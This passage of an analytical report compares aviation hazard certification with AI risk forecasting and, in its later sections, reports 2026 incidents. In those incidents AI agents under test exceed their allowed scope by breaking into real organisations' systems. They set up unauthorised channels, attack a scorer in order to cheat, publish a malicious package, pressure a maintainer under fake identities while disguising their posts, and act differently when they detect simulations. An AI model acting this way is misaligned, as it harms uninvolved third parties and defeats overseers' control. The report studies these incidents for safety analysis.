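An aircraft's record sometimes carries over to a wider mission. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. To cross oceans, airlines had to fly them on detours or use aircraft with more engines. In 1985 the FAA began to approve twin-engined jets for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes. Pilots and regulators call these flights ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations.

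Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the same combination of aircraft and engine before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at that distance before it could fly 180. Under the current rules for approving designs, in Appendix K to Part 25 of the US aviation regulations, the standard route to approval requires 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet. For approval to fly 180 minutes from an airport, the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must be no higher than 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. An aircraft type that only just met this standard would have had about five shutdowns in 250,000 hours, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

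The rate matters because an aircraft that loses one engine depends on the other until it lands. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the probability that the remaining engine stops during a three-hour diversion is

3 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.00006,

or about 1 in 17,000. This is the risk after one engine has already stopped, which is itself rare. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. Contaminated fuel or a mechanic's repeated mistake could stop both engines, much as one error stopped both of Ariane's guidance units. The rules therefore restrict airlines from working on the same critical system in both engines during one maintenance visit.

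Records from shorter routes were useful because an engine two hours from land runs in much the same conditions as an engine half an hour from land. The main differences are that a failure is more dangerous and a diversion takes longer. Engineers could list the consequences, such as that the cargo hold's fire suppression system has to last until the aircraft lands. Appendix K lets a manufacturer make up for missing hours with experience from other aircraft, but a significant part of the total must come from the aircraft it wants approved.

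The Boeing 777 had no service record when the FAA approved it for 180 minutes in May 1995, shortly before its first passenger flight. Boeing relied on extra testing instead. It flew a 777 on about 1,000 flights that imitated airline service, and the engine maker ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground. European authorities limited the 777 to 120 minutes at first and wanted a year of service before allowing 180.

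The tests could not have measured the shutdown rate. An engine that just meets the 180-minute standard shuts down once in 50,000 hours, so 1,000 flights would probably pass without a shutdown even if the engines were several times worse than the standard. The evidence was mostly about the causes of shutdowns. Appendix K now has a separate route for new types, which requires the manufacturer to identify problems on its earlier aircraft and show what it has done to prevent them on the new one. The mission was no longer new in 1995, so Boeing could draw on such lessons from its 767s, which had been flying far from airports for ten years.

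In effect, the FAA dealt with one unknown at a time. The 767 was already in service when it began flying the longer routes, and by the time the 777 arrived, regulators knew what an aircraft needed for those routes.

### The Osprey at Marana

The V-22 Osprey was a new machine on a partly new mission. It is a tiltrotor, with a large rotor at each wingtip in a housing, or nacelle, that swivels. It can hover with the nacelles upright and flies like a propeller aircraft with them pointing forward. The US Marine Corps wanted it for carrying troops into landing zones, which helicopters had done for decades. But the Osprey approaches a landing zone at an aeroplane's speed and converts to hovering flight on the way down, which no helicopter does. If a mission is defined only by the job, the Osprey belongs with the 787, as a new machine on a known mission.

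During an evaluation exercise in April 2000, two Ospreys were making this approach at night to an airport in Marana, Arizona. The second pilot began to swivel his nacelles 11 seconds after the leader and had trouble keeping his position. His aircraft climbed briefly and then sank at more than 3,900 feet per minute. At about 300 feet it rolled out of control and hit the ground upside down, killing 19 Marines.

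The US Secretary of Defense appointed the Panel to Review the V-22 Program after safety problems with the aircraft. The panel attributed the crash to vortex ring state, which happens when a rotorcraft descends fast with little forward speed. The air rising past the rotor approaches the speed of the air that the rotor is pushing down. The rotor then loses lift, and adding power makes the problem worse.

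Helicopter pilots know the condition well and learn to avoid it. They usually get a warning because the helicopter vibrates noticeably. With enough height, they can lower the nose, gain speed and fly out. Otherwise, they usually land hard. The US Navy and Marine Corps had recorded six such helicopter accidents since 1988. Five were hard landings with some damage, and one was a total loss.

The Osprey's two rotors are side by side, so one can enter vortex ring state while the other keeps producing lift. To turn at low speed, the Osprey tilts one rotor forward and the other back, which can push a rotor into vortex ring state if it is already close to it. The aircraft then rolls towards the side that has lost lift, and the pilot or the automatic controls can make the roll worse by trying to correct it. With enough height, the roll may carry the aircraft out of the condition, but at 300 feet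 there is no room to recover.

Engineers had foreseen part of this. A 1995 safety record listed loss of lift from vortex ring state as potentially catastrophic but unlikely, with training as the control. It did not mention a roll. The pilots' manual warned against sinking faster than 800 feet per minute at less than 40 knots, but the warning was in the wrong section. The panel found that a possible reason was that the Army and the Navy used the terms "power settling" and "settling with power" in opposite senses. The engineers who wrote the safety record and the warning had both trained as Army pilots.

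Testing had not filled the gap. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) that managers had cut a set of flight tests, including those on vortex ring state, from 103 conditions to 49 to save time and money. Pilots flew only 33. The full programme might not have revealed the roll. The fastest low-speed descent the panel recorded before the crash was 1,700 feet per minute. In later tests, pilots entered full vortex ring state seven times, at 2,600 to 3,900 feet per minute.

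Helicopters' operating history also provided less information than it appeared to. GAO quoted the Pentagon's test office as saying that this part of the flight envelope had historically not been examined for other military rotorcraft, which relied on restrictions that were not specific to the aircraft. Avoiding the danger area had worked well enough for helicopters, so nobody had needed to measure exactly where it began. After Marana, the Navy's testers measured this for the Osprey. According to Lewis in FlightGlobal, they found that a pilot could recover by swivelling the nacelles forward, and they planned to determine for the first time where the one-sided roll began.

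The Marana crash is therefore evidence of something between a new defect and an entirely new hazard. Vortex ring state was familiar, but the Osprey's layout turned it into a violent roll, and any tiltrotor with side-by-side rotors could roll the same way. The old precaution of avoiding fast descents at low speed still applied, and the pilot had exceeded the manual's limit by a wide margin. But because of the layout, he had less warning than he would have had in a helicopter, and his mistake was much more dangerous.

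Most of the Osprey's other known hazards could also occur in a helicopter. The panel compared the Osprey's safety issues with those of an imaginary helicopter of similar size with fly-by-wire controls. It found that none of the high-risk issues, and only about 5% of the medium-risk ones, were peculiar to tiltrotors.

The Osprey had few hazards peculiar to it, but its rate of serious accidents from 2015 to 2024 generally exceeded those of the Navy and Air Force fleets of aeroplanes and helicopters, according to a later GAO finding quoted by Defense One (2025). That period began 15 years after the Marana crash, so the high rate was not confined to the aircraft's early service. The comparison does not separate the effect of the aircraft from that of its demanding missions. In *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Moldafsky (2026) called for more oversight and better sharing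 of safety information among the Osprey's operators.

### The official list of accident categories

A few accidents cannot show how often a new mission brings a new category of hazard. A broader but cruder test is the list that aviation authorities use to sort accidents and incidents. A joint team of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the list. *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2013) contains 36 categories, including one for anything that fits nowhere else. ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has the same 36 and a record of revisions since 2004.

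| Date | Main changes | Reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | New category for external loads | Helicopter operations |
| 2008 | New categories for glider towing and for loss of lift in flight | Light aircraft operations |
| 2008 | New categories for bird strikes and for hitting obstacles during take-off or landing | Bird strikes had been under "other" |
| 2011–2013 | Notes on lost radio links, control failures and launch equipment | Unmanned aircraft |
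| 2013 | New categories for wildlife, medical emergencies and navigation errors | Wildlife replaced a narrower category for animals on runways; medical emergencies had partly been under cabin events |
| 2017 | Notes on exhausted batteries and on vortex ring state | Electric and unmanned aircraft; rotorcraft |

None of these entries gives a new airliner type as the reason for a category, although the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 both entered service during the period. The three additions that the team attributed to particular aircraft came from helicopters and light aircraft, which do work that airliners don't, such as carrying loads on cables and towing gliders. This pattern fits the argument's contrast between new machines and new missions.

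The 2008 additions to the list show that different missions have different hazards, but they do not show that a new mission will produce hazards nobody has met before. Helicopters and gliders had been flying for decades before the team added them. Some of the new categories did not involve a change of mission. Birds had been hitting aircraft since the early days of flight, but the team gave bird strikes their own category only in 2008.

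The team's own history also contains contrary evidence. CAST and ICAO set it up in 1999 partly because existing lists often had no place for emerging hazards from new technologies and aircraft, according to the reference article *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*. New machines had therefore exposed gaps in earlier lists, even if they did not add headings to the team's list.

Like Airbus' shorter list, this one has headings broad enough to cover a new hazard without being changed. The 787's battery fires fit under "fire/smoke (non-impact)", along with every other fire that did not result from a crash. Vortex ring state comes under loss of control in flight, whether the aircraft falls upright or rolls upside down. If a drone runs out of battery power, investigators file the event under fuel.

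Part of the difficulty is that the list sorts events rather than the hazards behind them, so an event category can stay the same while the causes within it change completely. The same team lists hazards separately in CICTT (2014), under families such as environmental and human hazards.

Unmanned aircraft, for example, have pilots on the ground who control them over a radio link, so losing that link can mean losing control of the aircraft. This could not happen in the same way to an aircraft with its pilot on board. Yet the team covered it with notes under two existing categories, loss of control and system failure, without adding a new one.

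## When a hazard category counts as new

The CAST/ICAO team could file lost radio links under existing categories because those categories are broad. If they had been narrower, the team would have needed a new category for the same faults in the same drones. Anyone who compares new aircraft with new AI models has to choose between broad and narrow categories for every event.

The table describes two events at three levels of detail. One is the battery fire on the 787 at Boston. In the other, an AI agent doing a task breaks into an outside company's systems without being told to, as some agents did in 2026.

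| Level | The battery fire | The agent's break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fire damage | Stolen data |
| Accident category | Failure of a component | Unauthorised access to a computer |
| Causal path | A short circuit in one lithium-ion cell starts thermal runaway, which spreads to the other cells | An agent looking for a way to finish its task finds a weakness in an outsider's system and uses it |

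At the first two levels, both events are old. Parts of aircraft had failed and caught fire long before the 787, and people have broken into computers for decades. At the level of the causal path, both events are partly new, and some old controls do not work against the new part. The FAA's rules for nickel-cadmium batteries were inadequate for lithium-ion ones. The threat of prison deters some human intruders but not an AI agent, although fixing known software weaknesses helps against both.

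Categories can be even finer. The Boston fire started in one of two particular cells in a particular battery, and no earlier fire had started there. Whatever the records contain, sorting this finely makes every accident new, so premise 2 is false and premise 4 is true, while sorting only by harm reverses both results.

Forecasters need categories in which past failures are evidence about future ones, and neither extreme provides them. Engineers need categories in which a control that worked before will probably work again. Defining a hazard category by its causal path and its controls serves both purposes, but it leaves open how similar two paths must be to belong to the same category. Regulators face a practical version of this question whenever a company wants to use evidence about an old product to support a new one.

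### Changes to an approved aircraft

When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft type, the FAA has to decide whether the changed aircraft must meet today's safety standards or may keep to the older ones. The changed product rule, which the US government's online code publishes as eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, makes today's standards the default for the change and the areas it affects. The manufacturer may use an earlier version of a standard in three situations:

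1. The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
2. The FAA finds that the change does not affect the area in question.
3. The FAA finds that meeting the current standard would not contribute materially to safety, or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval. If even today's standards are inadequate because a feature is novel or unusual, the FAA adds special conditions, as it did for the 787's batteries. For the most extensive changes, eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for approval of a new type.

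The criterion about assumptions is the closest to a test of whether a hazard is new. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *AC 21.101-1B* (2016), gives as examples pressurising a previously unpressurised cabin and operating a land-based aeroplane from water. It counts an aircraft's "role or mission" among the assumptions, so a new job can make a change significant, much as premises 3 and 4 suggest. If the accounts model were an aircraft, moving from answering questions about invoices to paying them would probably be a significant change.

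The rule also covers gradual change. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the agency adopted the rule in 2000 because small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. In an example from the 2016 guidance, an aircraft's weight has already increased by 4% and then 3% under the old standards, so a manufacturer that proposes a further 5% must treat the change as an increase of about 12%. AI developers that release several modest updates a year could use a similar rule, because each update may look small on its own.

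The manufacturer proposes how to classify a change, and the FAA makes the final decision. The manufacturer starts with a high-level description, such as "thrust increase", and does not yet have to give complex technical details. Such a description could leave out software that comes with new engines, such as the 737 MAX's MCAS. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider handling and any part whose function changes, but someone still has to notice that the function has changed. Since the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012), manufacturers have had to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects. If they wrongly mark an area as unaffected, a hazard there can go unreviewed.

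For AI, the larger gap is that the rule applies only when someone wants to change an approved design. An aircraft's approval limits how airlines may use it, so many new uses require a new approval, but a customer can usually connect an existing AI model to a payment system without asking any regulator.

The FAA may change the test. In 2024 it chartered an advisory committee, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) says that the definition of "assumptions" has been hard to apply consistently, and reports a perception that people use it as a "wild card" to classify changes as significant. The committee proposes that the assumptions should count as invalid when a change introduces or modifies hazards so much that the manufacturer cannot reuse its original way of showing compliance, for example because the change requires new test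 methods. One of the committee's examples is removing the pilot from the aircraft.

This proposal is only advice, but it would replace a vague question with one that engineers can check. It would still miss a hazard that the old tests cannot detect, because engineers might see no reason to change those tests. For example, the environmental tests of Ariane's guidance unit could not have revealed the overflow.

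### Medical devices and "substantial equivalence"

Most medical devices that need review before sale in the United States reach the market by comparison with an older device, called the predicate. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, puts the share at 98% and defends the system as right for most devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces as *FDA action on a premarket notification*, the conditions are:

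1. The new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
2. It has the same technological characteristics. If it has different ones, data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate, and it must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness".
3. The FDA has not removed the predicate from the market, and no court has found it misbranded or adulterated.

The condition about technology distinguishes technology that raises a new question from technology that only gives a worse answer to an old one. For a blood-sugar meter with a new kind of sensor, the main question is still how accurate the readings are, and the manufacturer can answer it with data. A meter that also injects insulin according to its own readings raises a different question, because a wrong reading can now harm the patient before anyone sees it. It also has a different intended use. The accounts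 model changed in a similar way when it began paying invoices.

The FDA has faced a similar sorting problem. In 1988, GAO noted in *FDA's Implementation of Premarket Notification* that the law did not define substantial equivalence and that its history allowed two readings. The strict reading would rule out equivalence for any variation in materials, design or energy source from devices sold before 1976, while the looser one would do so only for variations that could materially affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* explains that judging equivalence too broadly would let devices with new uses or new risks onto the market without adequate control, while judging it too narrowly would put companies through full approval unnecessarily. The current regulation is closer to the looser reading.

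The test works best for products with a definite purpose. Device makers have to say what their products are for, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires supporting data when they market a device for "a new or different indication for use". A general-purpose AI model has no such definite purpose. If its intended use is to carry out users' requests, then every chat model and every agent has the same intended use, and the first condition excludes none of them.

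Another weakness is that the predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an earlier device. Small differences can then add up over a series of devices until the last is very different from the first. The FDA's conditions, unlike the FAA's rule, do not require anyone to add up these differences. Such a series could grow long within a few years for AI models, because developers replace them much faster than most hospitals replace equipment. If nobody has noticed a hazard in the predicate, a new device with the same hazard can also pass the comparison, because it looks no worse.

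### AI models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The European Union has a test written for AI in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. Developers can choose to follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 such developers.

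These developers must assess each model's systemic risks before release, but they can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They also do not have to bring in independent evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on that risk. Developers of such models can also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

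The earlier model must first qualify as a "safe reference model" for that risk:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures, and about the access and tools it has.
3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

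The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
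3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

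A new AI generation that clearly outperforms its predecessor will normally fail this test's benchmark condition, even if it brings no new hazard. The exemption is therefore more useful for smaller or cheaper models than for the generations that premise 3 is about. A strict test makes sense for deciding when to call in outside evaluators, but failing it is not evidence of a new hazard category.

Some hazards could still get past these conditions. A model released before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference without having completed the full assessment. The conditions also depend heavily on what the developer knows or foresees. For example, two models might have equal scores, but the developer might give the newer one access to more tools. The third condition does not list tools among the differences to compare, although the code expects similar models to have similar access. To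 catch a hazard created by the added tools, the developer would have to foresee a new path to harm or recognise other grounds for concern.

The code also compares models one risk at a time, and the four risks it specifies are very broad: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A new kind of cyberattack would still fall under cyber offence. To count as systemic, a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so the theft of one company's money would not qualify.

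### What people mean by "hazard"

All these tests would be easier to apply if experts agreed on what a hazard is. The FAA's advisory committee found that the word could have many meanings, even though US aviation regulations define it. According to Khlaaf, writers on AI often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably. A risk, unlike a hazard, includes how likely and how severe the harm is, and "threat" is a term from security.

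In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine how AI developers and researchers use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They find "potentially some inconsistencies" in how this work analyses hazards. One influential framework considers only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while another has a broader scope. They ask whether goal misspecification, in which designers give an AI system an objective that differs from what they want, is a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars.

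In the terms used so far, it is a hazard in both cases. The size of the loss is part of the harm, as with the aircraft that takes too long to stop on runways of different lengths. Larger consequences are a good reason for stronger controls, but they do not put a hazard in a new category.

Feakins and colleagues are not entirely consistent either. They define a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, but one of their two examples is a model's CBRN capabilities, which are not an event. A capability becomes part of a hazard when someone who wants to build a weapon has access to it. If every new capability counted as a hazard, premise 4 would follow from premise 3 by definition, without any need for evidence.

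### A working test

The regulators all test for a relevant difference between the old product and the new one. The FAA's rule focuses on changes to a design and its assumptions, the FDA's on intended use and safety questions, and the EU's on capabilities. This report combines these concerns in the three questions below, which no regulator uses as a test.

1. **Does the path to harm need the new capability?** For aircraft and rockets, a new design feature or new flight conditions take the place of a capability.
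2. **Do existing controls interrupt the path?**
3. **Does any past record include that kind of use?**

A hazard category is new if the path to harm needs the new capability and existing controls do not interrupt it. For premise 4 to hold, the answer to the question about past records must also be "no", meaning that no operating history covers the category. The table applies the test to four of the earlier cases.

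| Hazard | Needs something new? | Do existing controls interrupt it? | Past record of that use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow on Ariane 5 | Yes, a faster build-up of horizontal velocity | Yes, a check on the conversion, but the programmers had left it out | No |
| Deep stall in the One-Eleven | Yes, a T-tail with engines at the rear | No, the elevators could not lower the nose | None in airline service |
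| Thermal runaway in the 787 | Yes, large lithium-ion batteries | No, the older battery rules were inadequate | Only from other uses, mostly on the ground |
| Sudden roll in the Osprey | Yes, side-by-side rotors | Yes, if the pilot avoids fast descents at low speed | Only from helicopters |

By this test, deep stall and thermal runaway were new categories for airliners, while the overflow and the Osprey's roll were not. None of the four had a past record that closely matched the new use, so a forecaster can lack a usable base rate even for a hazard in an old category. Because these are all cases that went wrong, they cannot show how common new categories or missing base rates are.

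A hidden payment order can lead to theft through the accounts model only because that model can make payments. The old chat model could have read the same order, but at worst it would have given a misleading answer. Whether existing controls would prevent the theft depends on the company. If a person approves every large payment, a fraudster cannot steal a large sum at once but might still take many small ones. Clerks' records include many forged invoices, but none with orders that only a machine would obey. The hazard is therefore new, at least for small payments, and has no closely comparable record.

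The test still requires judgement because few controls work perfectly, so the answer about controls is often a matter of degree. The word "need" also excludes some serious dangers. The EU's code includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in its definition of cyber offence. If skilled attackers could already carry out an attack, the path to harm does not need AI, and the category is old. AI could still make such attacks far more frequent, and a forecaster who relied on the old rate would then badly underestimate them.

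The test's main advantage is that it applies to both AI models and aircraft. Someone who calls the agent's break-in an old hazard because hackers have always existed must also call thermal runaway old because aircraft have always caught fire.

### New and unforeseen hazards

A hazard can be new even if it was expected, although people often use "new" to mean "unexpected". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described reward hacking years before today's agents existed. In reward hacking, an AI system finds a way to score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. If an agent now cheats on a task by tampering with the program that marks its work, people had already foreseen that kind of behaviour. The hazard category may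 still be new, because the path to harm can require access and skills that no earlier system had.

The 787's batteries also posed a hazard that was both new and foreseen, since the FAA described thermal runaway years before the fire at Boston. Ariane 5, by contrast, had an old kind of fault that nobody on the project foresaw in that variable. The Osprey's engineers foresaw the loss of lift but not the roll.

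Regulations do not always separate the two ideas. The US aviation definition that the FAA's advisory committee cites limits hazards to things that could "foreseeably" cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Under the EU's code, a developer can treat a model as similarly safe partly because it does not foresee a different path to harm. Both limits make the number of recognised hazards depend on how hard people have looked, though they are reasonable in law because a company cannot plan for something nobody could have imagined.

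Foreseeing a hazard lets people design a control and decide what to monitor before any harm occurs, but it doesn't give them a rate, as the 787's batteries showed. In 2016, researchers could describe reward hacking in some detail, but they had no record of agents working in real companies from which to calculate a rate. Premise 4 can therefore be true of a hazard that experts have discussed for ten years.

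## Agents that act without step-by-step direction

Agents are the AI models most likely to bring new kinds of hazard, if any do. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of several real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are a good test of premises 3 and 4 because the capability was recent and the agents harmed people outside the tests.

### What changes when a model acts

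An older chat model in an accounts department produces text, and a clerk decides what to do with it. If the model gives the wrong bank details for a supplier, the clerk can notice before paying. A newer model working as an agent makes the payment itself, so a mistake takes effect at once unless the company has added a check.

Long tasks also give small errors more chances to do damage. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in a fraction p of its actions, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one in n actions is

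1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a harmful mistake on each action, its chance of making at least one over 2,000 actions is about 18%. In one security test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent took more than 2,000 actions.

One mistake can lead to the next. In January 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine set up for the purpose and retrieve a secret. The model accidentally made the machine unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept the run going, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then found an unrelated organisation's machine, treated it as part of the exercise and gained administrator access. It changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information.

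An early wrong conclusion can also distort how a model interprets later evidence. In a similar exercise, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system.

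The organisation whose machine Opus 4.6 entered had never chosen to use the model. A plane crash can also kill people on the ground who never chose to board the plane, but most victims are on board. An agent with internet access can reach almost anyone whose computer is online.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest known incident began in July at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, while the company was running several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software weaknesses. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff investigated at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research.

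OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some had exercises that were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, one agent set up an unauthorised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Much of this traffic was about cheating. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as solutions, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents took part. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

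In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

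METR's account is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The main facts are still fairly secure, because OpenAI also reports that its models broke into Hugging Face and communicated through unauthorised channels.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. It found the Opus 4.6 case later. The instructions in all four cases told the model that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected. The three incidents disclosed in July had different outcomes:

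- **Claude Opus 4.7** mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name. In one of four such runs, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
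- **An internal research model** broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model usually continued the attack.

OpenAI's models also broke into a real website after mistaking it for that of a fictional company with the same name, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The fictional company was part of a test run by Irregular, a security firm.

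The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found another set of incidents in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

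Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. These runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). By late October, Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

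These incidents do not give a reliable rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one transcript in 23,500. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is almost 2,000 times as high, but AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. Anthropic's first search also missed the Opus 4.6 case. Most of the tests ran without the safeguards on the developers' released models.

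### Tasks nobody assigned

These incidents are good evidence for one of the two parts of premise 3, that a new AI generation adds capabilities. Anthropic's models worked on their exercises for 10 to 34 hours at a time, and no chat model could have kept up an attack for that long.

People also give a new generation tasks that no predecessor performed, but the task in these tests was familiar. AISI gave the same exercise to seven models, and the newer ones went much further to complete it. Evaluators had commonly allowed internet access in such exercises. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

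An airline decides where a 787 flies, and the aircraft cannot add a stop of its own. The agents in AISI's runs had instructions that, according to OpenAI, listed the simulated networks they could attack. Yet one agent went beyond its assigned task and took up a campaign against a software maintainer.

Premise 4 therefore needs a small change. It attributes new hazards to the tasks people give a model, but hazards can also come from tasks an agent adds along the way. This strengthens the premise in one respect, because a company cannot predict an agent's hazards from the assigned task alone. Khlaaf's remedy, a separate assessment for each intended use, would also have to allow for unintended uses.

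It is uncertain how far these tests represent ordinary work. They asked the models to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when a user has not asked for a cyberattack. But in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, it also said that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". AISI (2026) similarly considers the failures relevant wherever models carry out long tasks without supervision.

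The stall tests of the One-Eleven are a fair comparison, because pilots took the aircraft to extremes that an airline would avoid and found a real hazard without learning how often it would have occurred on passenger flights. The difference is that everyone on board the One-Eleven was part of the test.

### How the rate changes from model to model

A new AI generation can also change how often a known hazard leads to harm. AISI measured this by testing three OpenAI models in a simulation of the kind of supply-chain attack it had seen in July, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody asked the models to carry out such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 incident with newer Claude models.

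| Simulation | What the testers counted | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | GPT-5.5: none; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| Anthropic | Runs with a severely harmful action | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the same kind of attack as GPT-6 Astra, so the nearly fivefold increase between the two models is not evidence of a new category of hazard.

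GPT-5.5 is a more interesting case, because a change from no attacks to some could mean that a new hazard had appeared, though it could also be chance. If a model makes no attacks in 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Part of the increase may come from skill. AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so a model that tries just as often but hacks better will complete more of them. GPT-6 Astra does hack better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved another of AISI's simulated networks in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

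Which model is safer may also depend on the setting. OpenAI tested both models in realistic browsing and office work and found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. GPT-6 Astra might therefore be safer for the accounts department. OpenAI is judging its own product, but its finding and AISI's can both be true.

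In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models had a lower rate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident at AISI from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, which also suggests that it was unusually prone to this behavior. Replacing one model with another can therefore raise or lower a rate several-fold, and a forecaster who knows only that the model is newer cannot tell which will happen.

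Simulations are an imperfect test because a model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is in one. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

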